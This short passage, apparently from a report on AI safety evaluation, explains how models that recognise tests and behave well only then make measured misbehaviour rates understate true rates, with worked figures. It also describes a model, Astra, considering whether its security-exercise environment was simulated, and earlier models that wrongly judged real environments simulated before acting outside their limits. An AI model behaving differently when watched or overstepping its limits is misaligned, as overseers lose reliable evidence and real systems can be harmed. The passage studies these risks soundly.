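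Suppose a model recognizes a share r of tests and always behaves well in those. The measured rate is then (1 − r) times the true rate. If r is 50%, a measured rate of 0.17% means a true rate of 0.34%. If r is 99%, the true rate is 17%, and the bound is uninformative once n reaches 6. A model that recognized every test would have a measured rate of zero, however it behaved in deployment.

The error can also go the other way. In the security exercise, Astra often considered that its environment might be simulated. The AI Security Institute points out that if Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes this, the results are weaker evidence about real attacks. But in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their limits.
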